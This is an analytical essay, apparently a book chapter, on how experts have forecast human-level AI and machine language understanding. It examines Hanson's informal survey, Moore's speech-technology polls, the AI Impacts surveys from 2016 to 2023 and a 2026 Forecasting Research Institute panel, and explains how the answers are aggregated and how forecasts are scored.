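The survey gives some support to this suspicion. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in making a school timetable. Faltings said that computers had passed people at it 20 years earlier. Kautz said that they had been level with people then and had since moved ahead. Rossi said that the closely related field of constraint reasoning was only 10 percent of the way along and slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind, in which case the percentages depend heavily on the choice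 of task, which the question leaves open.

The goal can also move. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches people how much more "human-level AI" involves, so the goal recedes almost as fast as the field advances. Hanson's instruction to judge each field as researchers first conceived of it guards against redefining the field. But experts still have to imagine human-level performance, and they may underestimate or overestimate it.

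Hanson defended the estimates in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said that people who have worked in an area for a long time are the best source on how far it has to go, because they have seen many problems and know which simplifications make a demonstration work. He also cited a psychological theory that people neglect messy details when they think abstractly. He argued that researchers think abstractly if asked when AI will arrive, but if asked about 20 years of work on a particular problem, they remember everything that still doesn't work.

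This is a good reason to trust veterans about obstacles, but a weaker reason to trust them about how long the obstacles will last, since a single method may remove several at once. Hanson himself later wrote, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He meant that people think human-level AI is closer than it is, but if people are bad at judging distances, a method that depends on those judgments is unlikely to be reliable.

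### Whether the rate holds

Four of Hanson's respondents reported acceleration, which the simple formula does not account for. Others may have expected it without reporting it. Grace suggested that some researchers may take steady exponential growth for granted and not think of it as acceleration.

Growth in computing power gives a more specific reason to doubt these extrapolations. In the 20 years before Hanson began asking, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If that growth helped produce the progress, extrapolating the progress means extrapolating the growth too. A field that has covered 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years would need 19 more such periods, and therefore 10⁵⁷ times as much computing power, which is physically unattainable. Either human-level AI needs far less and will arrive sooner, or the growth will stop and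 the past rate of progress will no longer be a reliable guide. The objection is weaker against Cardie's 80 years, which would require four more periods and a trillionfold increase. It fails if progress is limited mainly by ideas rather than computing power.

In *This Time Isn't Different*, Hanson responded to people who pointed to better hardware. He wrote that excitement about automation had boomed every few decades for centuries, and that most of these booms had featured cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, yet machines had displaced workers slowly and steadily. He explained this by supposing that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to do them. For example, if the required abilities are spread evenly over ten factors of ten, and machines become ten times better each decade, they will take over another tenth of the jobs every decade. Machines then improve exponentially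 but take over jobs at a constant rate, finishing in a century.

The explanation works only if the tasks are spread evenly across levels of ability. If many of them need about the same level, machines will make little visible progress for a long time and then master many tasks together. In the 2019 interview, Hanson also accepted that past experience would stop being relevant if the "regime" changed, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field. He thought the regime was still similar. But the tools for language had started to change in 2018, when researchers began training very large networks on plain text.

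### Small steps or large ones

For the same average wait, human-level AI is more likely to arrive very early if it depends on one big discovery than if it depends on many small ones. Hanson gave the example of an average wait of 200 years. If one big discovery could bring human-level AI at any time, the chance is about half a percent every year, starting with the next one. The imaginary forecaster Ada reasoned this way about her century. If human-level AI instead takes many small discoveries, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the wait will be close to 200 years, perhaps 10 percent more or less.

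Hanson thought the second picture was much nearer the truth, a point he had disputed with Yudkowsky since 2008. He cited research on innovation in general, in which most of the gains come from many small improvements. The best locomotives became faster and more efficient along a fairly smooth curve. Similarly, the most cited papers in every research field receive a fairly small share of all citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, was a large step, but not unusually large by the standards of the previous 70 years. He also believed that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, so there was probably no single big idea left to find. Examples of one innovation greatly improving a whole system could have changed his mind.

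Language researchers soon reported something similar. Thomas McCoy told Quanta Magazine that a rival's work often makes a single project pointless, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. Iz Beltagy said that many problems people were working on disappeared in a day. Christopher Potts had tested GPT-3 with logic questions to show his group that it was only a "party trick", but had to tell them it was more than that.

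Still, results can jump without a sudden discovery. While checking entries for a public ranking of language programs, Sam Bowman noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale. The way researchers score programs can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, describes research on this by Rylan Schaeffer and others, using the example of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Small models get every answer wrong and models above a certain size get most of them right, but scores that give partial credit for correct digits rise steadily with size. If a model has to produce five digits and gets each one right half the time, only 3 percent of its answers will be entirely correct. At 90 percent per digit, this rises to 59 percent, and at 99 percent, to 95 percent.

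Hanson could therefore be right about small steps but wrong about the date. An expert who counts finished tasks will see almost no progress for years, even while programs steadily improve at every part of those tasks.

### Whether every subfield has to arrive

A forecast for human-level AI also needs a rule for combining the subfields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. But Grace pointed out that a few fast-moving subfields might be enough, in which case the median is irrelevant. An essential subfield might also not exist yet, and then the median would be too optimistic.

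Hanson answered the hope that a few would be enough by pointing to the 1960s. People then thought, he said, that a machine able to play chess would have to be smart enough to do anything, because they didn't appreciate how varied other tasks were. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was in the news, he gave a median estimate of roughly 2150 for human-level AI and said he was pretty sure it wouldn't come within 30 years. He judged progress by earnings. AI brought in only a small fraction of what computers did, computers a small fraction of what machines in general did, and machines much less than human workers. AI's share was rising very slowly.

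A forecast for language alone doesn't need this assumption unless language is AI-complete. Using Cardie's answer puts human-level language in 2093, about three centuries earlier than using the typical answer of 5 percent. Hanson's chess example is a poor guide to language models. A chess program can only play chess, but researchers could teach GPT-3 a new task by describing it in three or four lines of ordinary English. When one program works in many subfields, those subfields no longer advance independently.

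### Why a larger survey implied 36 years

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question as part of a larger survey. The researchers considered where their area stood when they started, where it stood now, and where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied". They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first point to the last their area had covered. This wording removes the ambiguity in Hanson's question.

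AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the constant-rate formula to 107 of these answers, leaving out areas that had already reached human level, and counted the years from 2020. The median was 36 years, or 2056. Hanson's survey gave 372 years, or 2392, which is what an answer of 5 percent in 2012 implies, since 380 years from 2012 is 372 years from 2020. In the larger survey, an answer of 13 percent progress in six years implies a date close to the median.

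Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that experience might explain the gap, because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field.

| Time in the field (2016 survey) | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

He was at least partly right. One possible reason is that progress had sped up, so newcomers had seen only the fast years. In the survey, 67 percent of respondents said that progress was accelerating. But the acceleration worked out above is too mild to explain why veterans' estimates in the survey were almost six times newcomers'. If the rate doubles every decade and the field has come 20 percent of the way in 20 years, a veteran who assumes a constant rate will expect another 80 years. On the same assumption, someone who joined five years ago will expect about 51. The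 true figure is 20, so both estimates are too high, but the veteran's is only 1.6 times the newcomer's. So either progress had sped up much more sharply, or newcomers overestimated how much progress they had seen, as AI Impacts suggests they might.

Experience doesn't explain why Hanson's veterans were so much more pessimistic than the eight in the larger survey. With samples this small, much of the difference could be chance. The larger survey also covered only machine learning researchers, so it missed areas of slow progress such as analogical reasoning. A review by Open Philanthropy described Hanson's respondents as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Grace wondered whether Hanson's conversational approach encouraged respondents to be modest or to agree with him, since their answers were close to his own.

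Respondents to the 2016 survey also gave a median of 2056 when asked directly for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence. The two methods can therefore produce the same date, and Hanson's forecast was much longer largely because of whom he asked.

### The language estimates in 2026

Cardie's 20 percent in 20 years is one percent a year. At that rate, natural language processing should have been about 33 percent of the way to human level by December 2026. Kautz's answer implies about 15 percent by the same date.

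Both figures are far too low for the field as researchers saw it in 1993, when its main tasks included parsing, translation and answering questions about a text. Programs now do most of this work about as well as people, at least in writing and in widely used languages. The leading models even beat the human volunteers on single tries at the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected. A figure of 33 percent would be hard to defend, though a strict judge might not put the field at 100 percent, because speech and consistency still lag.

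Norvig's own assessment changed just as much. In 2014 he thought deeper question answering had a long way to go. In 2023 he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that leading models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided someone can pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. In a later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said the change had come in about 2022, when general programs replaced those built for one purpose.

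If the yearly rate had doubled every decade, Cardie's field would have been about 60 percent of the way to its goal by the end of 2026 and would have reached it in 2033. That is closer to what happened, though probably still too slow. For Kautz's 10 percent, the same assumption gives about 25 percent by 2026 and arrival around 2046. Kautz had noticed the acceleration, which began around 2011, but noticing that a field has recently sped up isn't enough to predict how fast it will speed up next. The century-scale forecast would have failed even if his percentage had been accurate in 2016.

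## What polls of researchers found

Hanson put his question to about fifteen people, most of whom he happened to meet. Pollsters put the same questions to everyone in a defined group, such as the authors at a conference, and report how many replied. Since 1997 several teams have polled researchers about speech technology or AI in general. Typical answers range from a few years to more than a century, and much of that range comes from how the questions were worded.

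### Speech researchers, 1997 to 2021

Roger Moore, who studies speech technology at the University of Sheffield, has run the longest series of polls. In 1997 he gave twelve statements to attendees at a workshop on speech recognition and understanding in Santa Barbara, California, and asked them to write the year in which each would become true, or an X for "never". *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that 45 percent of the 180 attendees returned the form. Moore repeated the survey every six years and kept the original twelve statements, so readers can see whether the predicted dates changed.

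The 1997 answers were so discouraging that the speech researchers who attended agreed not to publish them, for fear of how funding agencies might react. The answers appeared only in 2005, along with those from 2003. Dostert also had a financial reason to announce an early date in 1954.

The table gives the median dates from *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) for the statements most closely related to understanding language.

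| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve original statements together | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for over ten minutes without realizing it isn't human | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Speech recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between people who share no language | not asked | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
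| Machines translate speech as well as a human interpreter | not asked | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2036 |
| Most interaction with computers is by speech and gesture | not asked | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

Until 2009, the predicted dates moved back by more years than had passed between polls. The median for the original statements was 13 years away in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009, then fell to 10 in 2015 and 9 in 2021. Over those 24 years, the milestones came only four years nearer. One respondent in 1997 joked in answer to every statement that it was ten years away, had been ten years away 25 years earlier, and would stay ten years away for another 25. Moore thought the joke was insightful because people did seem to predict that the solutions to most hard problems were a fixed number of years away.

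The median for the telephone conversation followed a different pattern, staying at 2050 for three rounds and then dropping by 15 years in a single round. It may have stayed at 2050 partly because people like round numbers. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016), an earlier report on the series, found a peak at 2050 in all four surveys available by then. Someone who meant "not soon" could have written 2050 in 1997 and again in 2009. The later drop looks more like a real change of mind, since the share who answered "never" also fell, from 36 percent in 2009 to 5 percent in 2015 and zero in 2021. Moore and Marxer suspect that the launch of Apple's Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning had made people more confident.

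A forecast date can move later because respondents expect less demand for a technology, not only because the problem looks harder. One of the original statements was that booking airline tickets by voice over the telephone would be "the norm". The median forecast went from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41 percent answered "never". Respondents explained that customers found it easier to book on the web.

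In 2003 Moore added a statement about when most speech recognizers would completely abandon n-grams. Recognizers then relied on this method, which predicts each word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur. The median answer was 2100, 97 years away, and 47 percent said never. By 2015 the median was 2030, 15 years away, and only 9 percent said never. The respondents were specialists judging how long their own methods would last, and a century-long forecast for language depends on the same kind of judgment.

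Moore also found in 2009 that people who had spent longer in the field were neither more nor less optimistic than newcomers. At least for speech, this is evidence against Hanson's suggestion that veterans expect longer waits because they have seen more obstacles.

The last round is the least reliable. Only 21 people replied, even though the workshop was online and well attended. If 13 percent of the field still believed a machine would never pass as human on the telephone, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 21 respondents would say so. Different people also attended each workshop, so some of the changes between rounds may be due to who answered.

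### Why the median and the mean disagree

Moore's first report used means. The overall mean went from 2056 in 1997 to 2055 in 2003, while the median date became ten years later over the same period.

A few extreme answers explain much of the difference between the mean and the median. In the 1997 poll, the median year for the statement about a telephone conversation was 2050, but the mean was 2128. About 57 people gave a year, and one of them answered 4001, which alone raised the mean by more than 30 years. An answer of 2060 would have had the same effect on the median.

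A mean also has to leave out everyone who answers "never", and this can reverse the apparent trend. Another of the original statements was that hoarseness from talking all the time would become a leading cause of absence from work, and that people would buy keyboards as an alternative. Between 1997 and 2003, the share who answered "never" rose from 68 to 79 percent, but the mean date, which covered only the remaining respondents, moved from 2103 to 2030. A median can count "never" as later than any date, so the median for this statement was "never" in both years.

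### Polls about human-level AI

The general polls were about much broader abilities than understanding language. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to four groups: participants in conferences on the theory of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31 percent) replied. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited researchers. Many of the other respondents had attended the conferences on general AI, probably because they thought general AI was within reach.

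AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed a more neutral group, authors who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. In 2016 they received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 738 replies in 2022 (17 percent) and 2,778 in October 2023 (15 percent). For the 2023 round, the team added four venues to the original two and paid each participant $50.

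Some participants forecast when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would actually do.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance for every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance for every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
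| 10% chance for every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance for every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The date of 2056 given earlier for the 2016 survey presumably comes from a different way of summarizing the answers.)

The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was released. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but that doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the original two venues gave similar answers to everyone else. The forecast date for machines doing every occupation changed even more, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, although the 2016 figure is based on only 97 people's answers.

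Only 15 percent of the researchers replied, and they might have had unusual opinions. Grace and colleagues compared samples of those who replied and those who didn't. The share who worked in industry was 61 percent as large among those who replied, and people with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. But neither citations nor time in the field made a significant difference to when researchers expected machines to be able to do every task. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the rest, but people in Asia were only slightly less likely to reply, so this can't have distorted the overall result much.

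A more serious weakness is that only 7.6 percent of participants said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. The others were experts on AI, but many may have come up with a date while filling in the form, which took a median of 16 minutes.

### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave half of its participants three probabilities, 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked for a number of years for each. It gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for a probability for each. For the question about every task, the last period was 40 years. Each participant therefore supplied three points on a timeline rather than a single year such as 2047.

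The analysts then drew a full curve for each person, using a family of curves called gamma distributions:

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ) dx

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. k controls the curve's shape, and θ controls how far it stretches into the future. A computer finds the values of k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the person's three points. With k = 1, the curve describes a forecaster like the imaginary Ada, who expects the same chance every year until the machine arrives.

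The analysts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which this average reaches 50 percent. That date is the median of an averaged forecast, which isn't the same as the median researcher's forecast.

To see how much this can matter, suppose there are three researchers who all reason like Ada, with medians of 10, 30 and 200 years. The average of their curves is

F(t) = 1 − (2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/30) + 2^(−t/200))/3

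The alternative is to take the middle probability for each year, which in this case always belongs to the researcher with the 30-year median.

| Method | Years to a 20% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three curves | 8 | 31 | 160 |
| Middle curve | 10 | 30 | 70 |

The two methods give nearly the same date for a 50 percent chance, but the average takes more than twice as long to reach 80 percent. By then the two more optimistic researchers are almost certain that the machine exists, so the average rises mainly as the pessimist's estimate does.

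Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 survey and found that the averaged forecast for automating every occupation doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Very few people would have chosen that year, but the average is so late because a sizable minority gave full automation almost no chance even over several centuries. When he took the median probability for each year and combined the questions about tasks and occupations, he got 20 percent by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He wasn't at all confident that the median is better than the average, and chose it mainly for convenience.

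Averaging the forecast years would be misleading because some participants wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. For a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years.

The choice of curve affects the combined result less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. One participant gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski tried curves that match all three points, and the combined result hardly changed.

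A single date also doesn't show how much the participants disagreed. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of them gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1 percent to 60 percent. The narrow band around the average curve in published graphs of the survey shows only how precisely the pollsters know the average. Readers could easily mistake it for agreement, but it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much.

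### How the wording moved the date

The 2023 survey has two large framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject.

Respondents asked for the year when there would be a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task gave a median of 20 years away. Those asked for the probability at set dates gave a median of only 30 percent at 20 years, and reached 50 percent at 40 years. The pollsters assigned people to the two versions of the question at random, so the groups should have held similar views. After curve fitting, the dates were 17 and 34 years away, still a factor of two apart. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and give them equal weight.

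The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. In 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

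An earlier version of the report, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggests several explanations:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People may have thought of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks.
- They may have forecast when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.
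- Before the question about occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go.

The last explanation fits Hanson's argument that people remember more obstacles when they think about particular problems. But it doesn't show that the later date is better, since people who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may give that job too much weight.

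The wording of the question determines whether a century looks like an extreme forecast. A researcher who said in 2023 that there was a 50 percent chance within 100 years would have been an outlier among people asked about tasks, 85 percent of whom gave 50 years or less. The same answer would have been unremarkable among people asked about occupations, where the median was 70 years and 85 percent gave 200 years or less.

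Readers have mostly heard about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

The 2023 participants also answered the question about fractional progress that AI Impacts had first asked in 2016. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median participant's own area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the survey's estimate of 24 years for every task, and much shorter than its estimate of 93 years for every occupation. Hanson's method had produced long estimates among his acquaintances, but in 2023 it produced one of the shortest.

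### Translation, essays and a bestselling novel

The AI Impacts surveys also covered narrower tasks, several of which involve language. Each participant considered only a few of them. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none had chosen to. The descriptions were fairly specific:

- Translation had to be about as good as that of a person who is fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator, for most types of text and most popular languages.
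- A high school history essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The example was a question about how whaling affected the industrial revolution.
- A novel or short story had to be good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list.

In 2016 the dates for a 50 percent chance were 2024 for translation, 2026 for the essay and 2049 for the novel. In 2019 a separate team polled 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 replied, about 20 percent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang and others, reports that the date for the novel had moved up to 2034. Zhang and others give the date from the 2016 survey as 2059, but the 2016 team published 2049, so the shift may have been 25 years or 15. They suggest that transformers may have caused it.

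Grace and colleagues measured how much the forecast dates changed between 2022 and 2023 among participants who had to name a year. They left out the most extreme answers before averaging.

| Task | Average shift toward the present | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel or story | 6.1 years | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Good answers to factual questions with no settled answer | 5.0 years | 1.1 to 8.9 |
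| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy room | 2.7 years | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Translating speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 2.7 years | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Translating text like an untrained bilingual | 2.7 years | −2.3 to 7.6 |
| High school history essay | 1.2 years | −0.2 to 2.7 |

All six forecast dates moved earlier, but the changes for text translation and the essay could be due to chance. Those two dates also had less room to move, since researchers already expected machines to do both tasks fairly soon.

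By 2023 the combined forecasts gave every language task at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. Only six of the 39 tasks were expected to take longer: installing the wiring in a house, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine learning paper, writing a new one, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. These researchers expected machines to handle language well before mathematics, although Silverstein had called language the last frontier of AI.

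Over the longer period, however, forecasts seem to have moved later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Part of this shift may come from how the question was asked. The pollsters kept all the old tasks on the list, including any that machines could already do, and asked how many years remained. If a task had become feasible in 2020, the earliest date a participant in 2023 could give was 2023. Moore avoided this problem by letting people enter years in the past.

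### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The newest figures come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the panel and sends it new questions every month. Many of the same people answer each time, so changes in the results are less likely to come from changes in who takes part.

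Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

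The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, they then estimated the year. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability and the year 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

The median of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century, so it is earlier than the median would be without that assumption. Someone who gives the event an 80 percent chance of happening this century, and a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of happening by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50 percent) and 2065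 (75 percent), which puts the overall median at roughly 2057 or 2058. The estimate is rough because the expert with the median probability and the one with the median year may be different people.

The panel's target leaves out physical work, which the AI Impacts surveys include, and this should bring the date forward. But the target is harder in other ways, because the system has to beat very good professionals, be on sale, and convince most of the panel. The last requirement could delay the date if panelists argue about whether a system qualifies, as people have argued about whether programs understand language. Because the targets differ, the panel's later date (2050, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey) does not show that experts became more pessimistic.

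### The question that no poll asked

None of these polls included a question about when machines would understand language. The closest question in the general surveys was about conversation. In 2023, 81 percent of the participants who received it thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would be able to "talk like a human expert on most topics". That is a demanding standard, but it covers only talking. The question also specified the year, so the answers don't show when participants expected such systems to arrive.

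Few of the polls sampled computational linguists specifically. The six venues in the 2023 survey cover machine learning and AI in general. Language researchers publish there too, but the results don't separate them from people who work on robots or vision. The 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers sampled the right group, but it asked whether a model could understand language, not when.

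The dates for human-level AI still limit how late a forecast for understanding language can be. Anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 must expect them to do every language task, such as translating a contract or explaining a poem, by then or earlier. This limit doesn't apply to someone who thinks, like Searle, that a machine could do every task and understand nothing.

Moore's telephone question comes closest to a dated forecast of understanding by people who worked on language. It has a clear criterion, and he asked it in the same words five times. In 1997 the median respondent thought a machine that could keep up a telephone conversation was 53 years away, and 30 percent thought it would never exist. By 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the median estimate had fallen to nine years.

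## How well expert forecasts have done

Many of the dates that experts gave have now passed, so readers can check those forecasts. Checking is hard, though, because forecasters often named a vague target or a date well beyond their own lifetimes.

### Scoring a forecast

In the simplest case, a forecaster gives the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a certain date. A common way to grade this is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Forecasters can't expect to do better by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of

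q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q.

Suppose Cleo joins Ada and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters who said that machine understanding was "a century away". Cleo's median forecast is 25 years, with the same chance every year. The table shows how all three would score after 25 years.

| Forecaster | Chance of arrival within 25 years | Score if the machine has arrived | Score if it hasn't |
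|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Ben | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cleo | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the machine hasn't arrived, Ben has a perfect score so far, but his forecast can't be confirmed until the other 75 years of the century have passed, and a machine in any of them would refute it. No single event would refute Ada's forecast, but evidence for it also builds up slowly. Fifty years without a machine would favor her forecast over Cleo's by a factor of 2.8, while a machine in the tenth year would favor Cleo's by a factor of about 3.3.

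Because of this asymmetry, every century forecast about language has either failed or is still open in 2026. Researchers made the earliest ones after computers began to process language in the 1950s, so none has reached its end date. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap, full substitute for human labor or change the economy just as much. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a long period before.

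*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests extracting from a vague forecast whatever part someone could observe. It even tries this with Searle's Chinese room, which seems to predict nothing about behavior. Suppose one team builds an AI from advanced algorithms and another builds one from modified human brains. Someone who agrees with Searle should expect the second AI to seem more conscious, since it is easier to seem conscious if you are. People could check that prediction, but it is much weaker than Searle's claim, and he might not have accepted it.

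### Ninety-five forecasts of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of AI. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. If the forecaster gave a year by which they thought it 50 percent likely, he used that. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint, which could be a date the forecaster never suggested. For example, McCarthy's "five to 500 years" becomes 2229.

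Small differences in wording could also change a forecast's recorded date considerably. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded up to two dates for each statement: the latest year by which the speaker implied that AI was unlikely, and the earliest by which they implied it was likely. If someone said only that AI won't exist by 2080, AI Impacts would record just the first date.

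Armstrong and Sotala found that the forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years, and concluded that experts added nothing. Of the forecasts they attributed to experts, 21 of 62 (34 percent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person had arrived at a date, and they agreed that the finding was wrong. The "expert" group contained forecasts that rested on expert intuition without further reasons, and the "non-expert" group included forecasts from experts who had given reasons. Five people, including the futurist Ray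 Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecasters' actual fields. In this table, AGI researchers are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
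| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but the cluster of forecasts at 10 to 25 years came largely from enthusiasts. Other AI researchers gave dates more than 75 years away almost as often as dates 10 to 25 years away, so a forecast of a century was not unusual for someone in Charniak's position.

The cluster of forecasts around 20 years also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. A reader of an essay by Yudkowsky compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls. Forecasters who think AI depends on a lucky discovery could reasonably say "20 years" for decades. But if they think it depends on steady work, their forecasts should get shorter as the work gets done.

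Most forecasts don't fit another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Schank's promise of smart machines within his lifetime is an exception. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 forecasters, and only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

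AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing ones, leaving 65 forecasts. Forecasts made before 2000 predicted about as long a wait as later ones. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

### Was the early hype real?

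People often discount forecasts that AI will arrive soon because researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised too much. There is some evidence for this view. The database contains only six forecasts from before 1980, but all six predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6 percent of the time.

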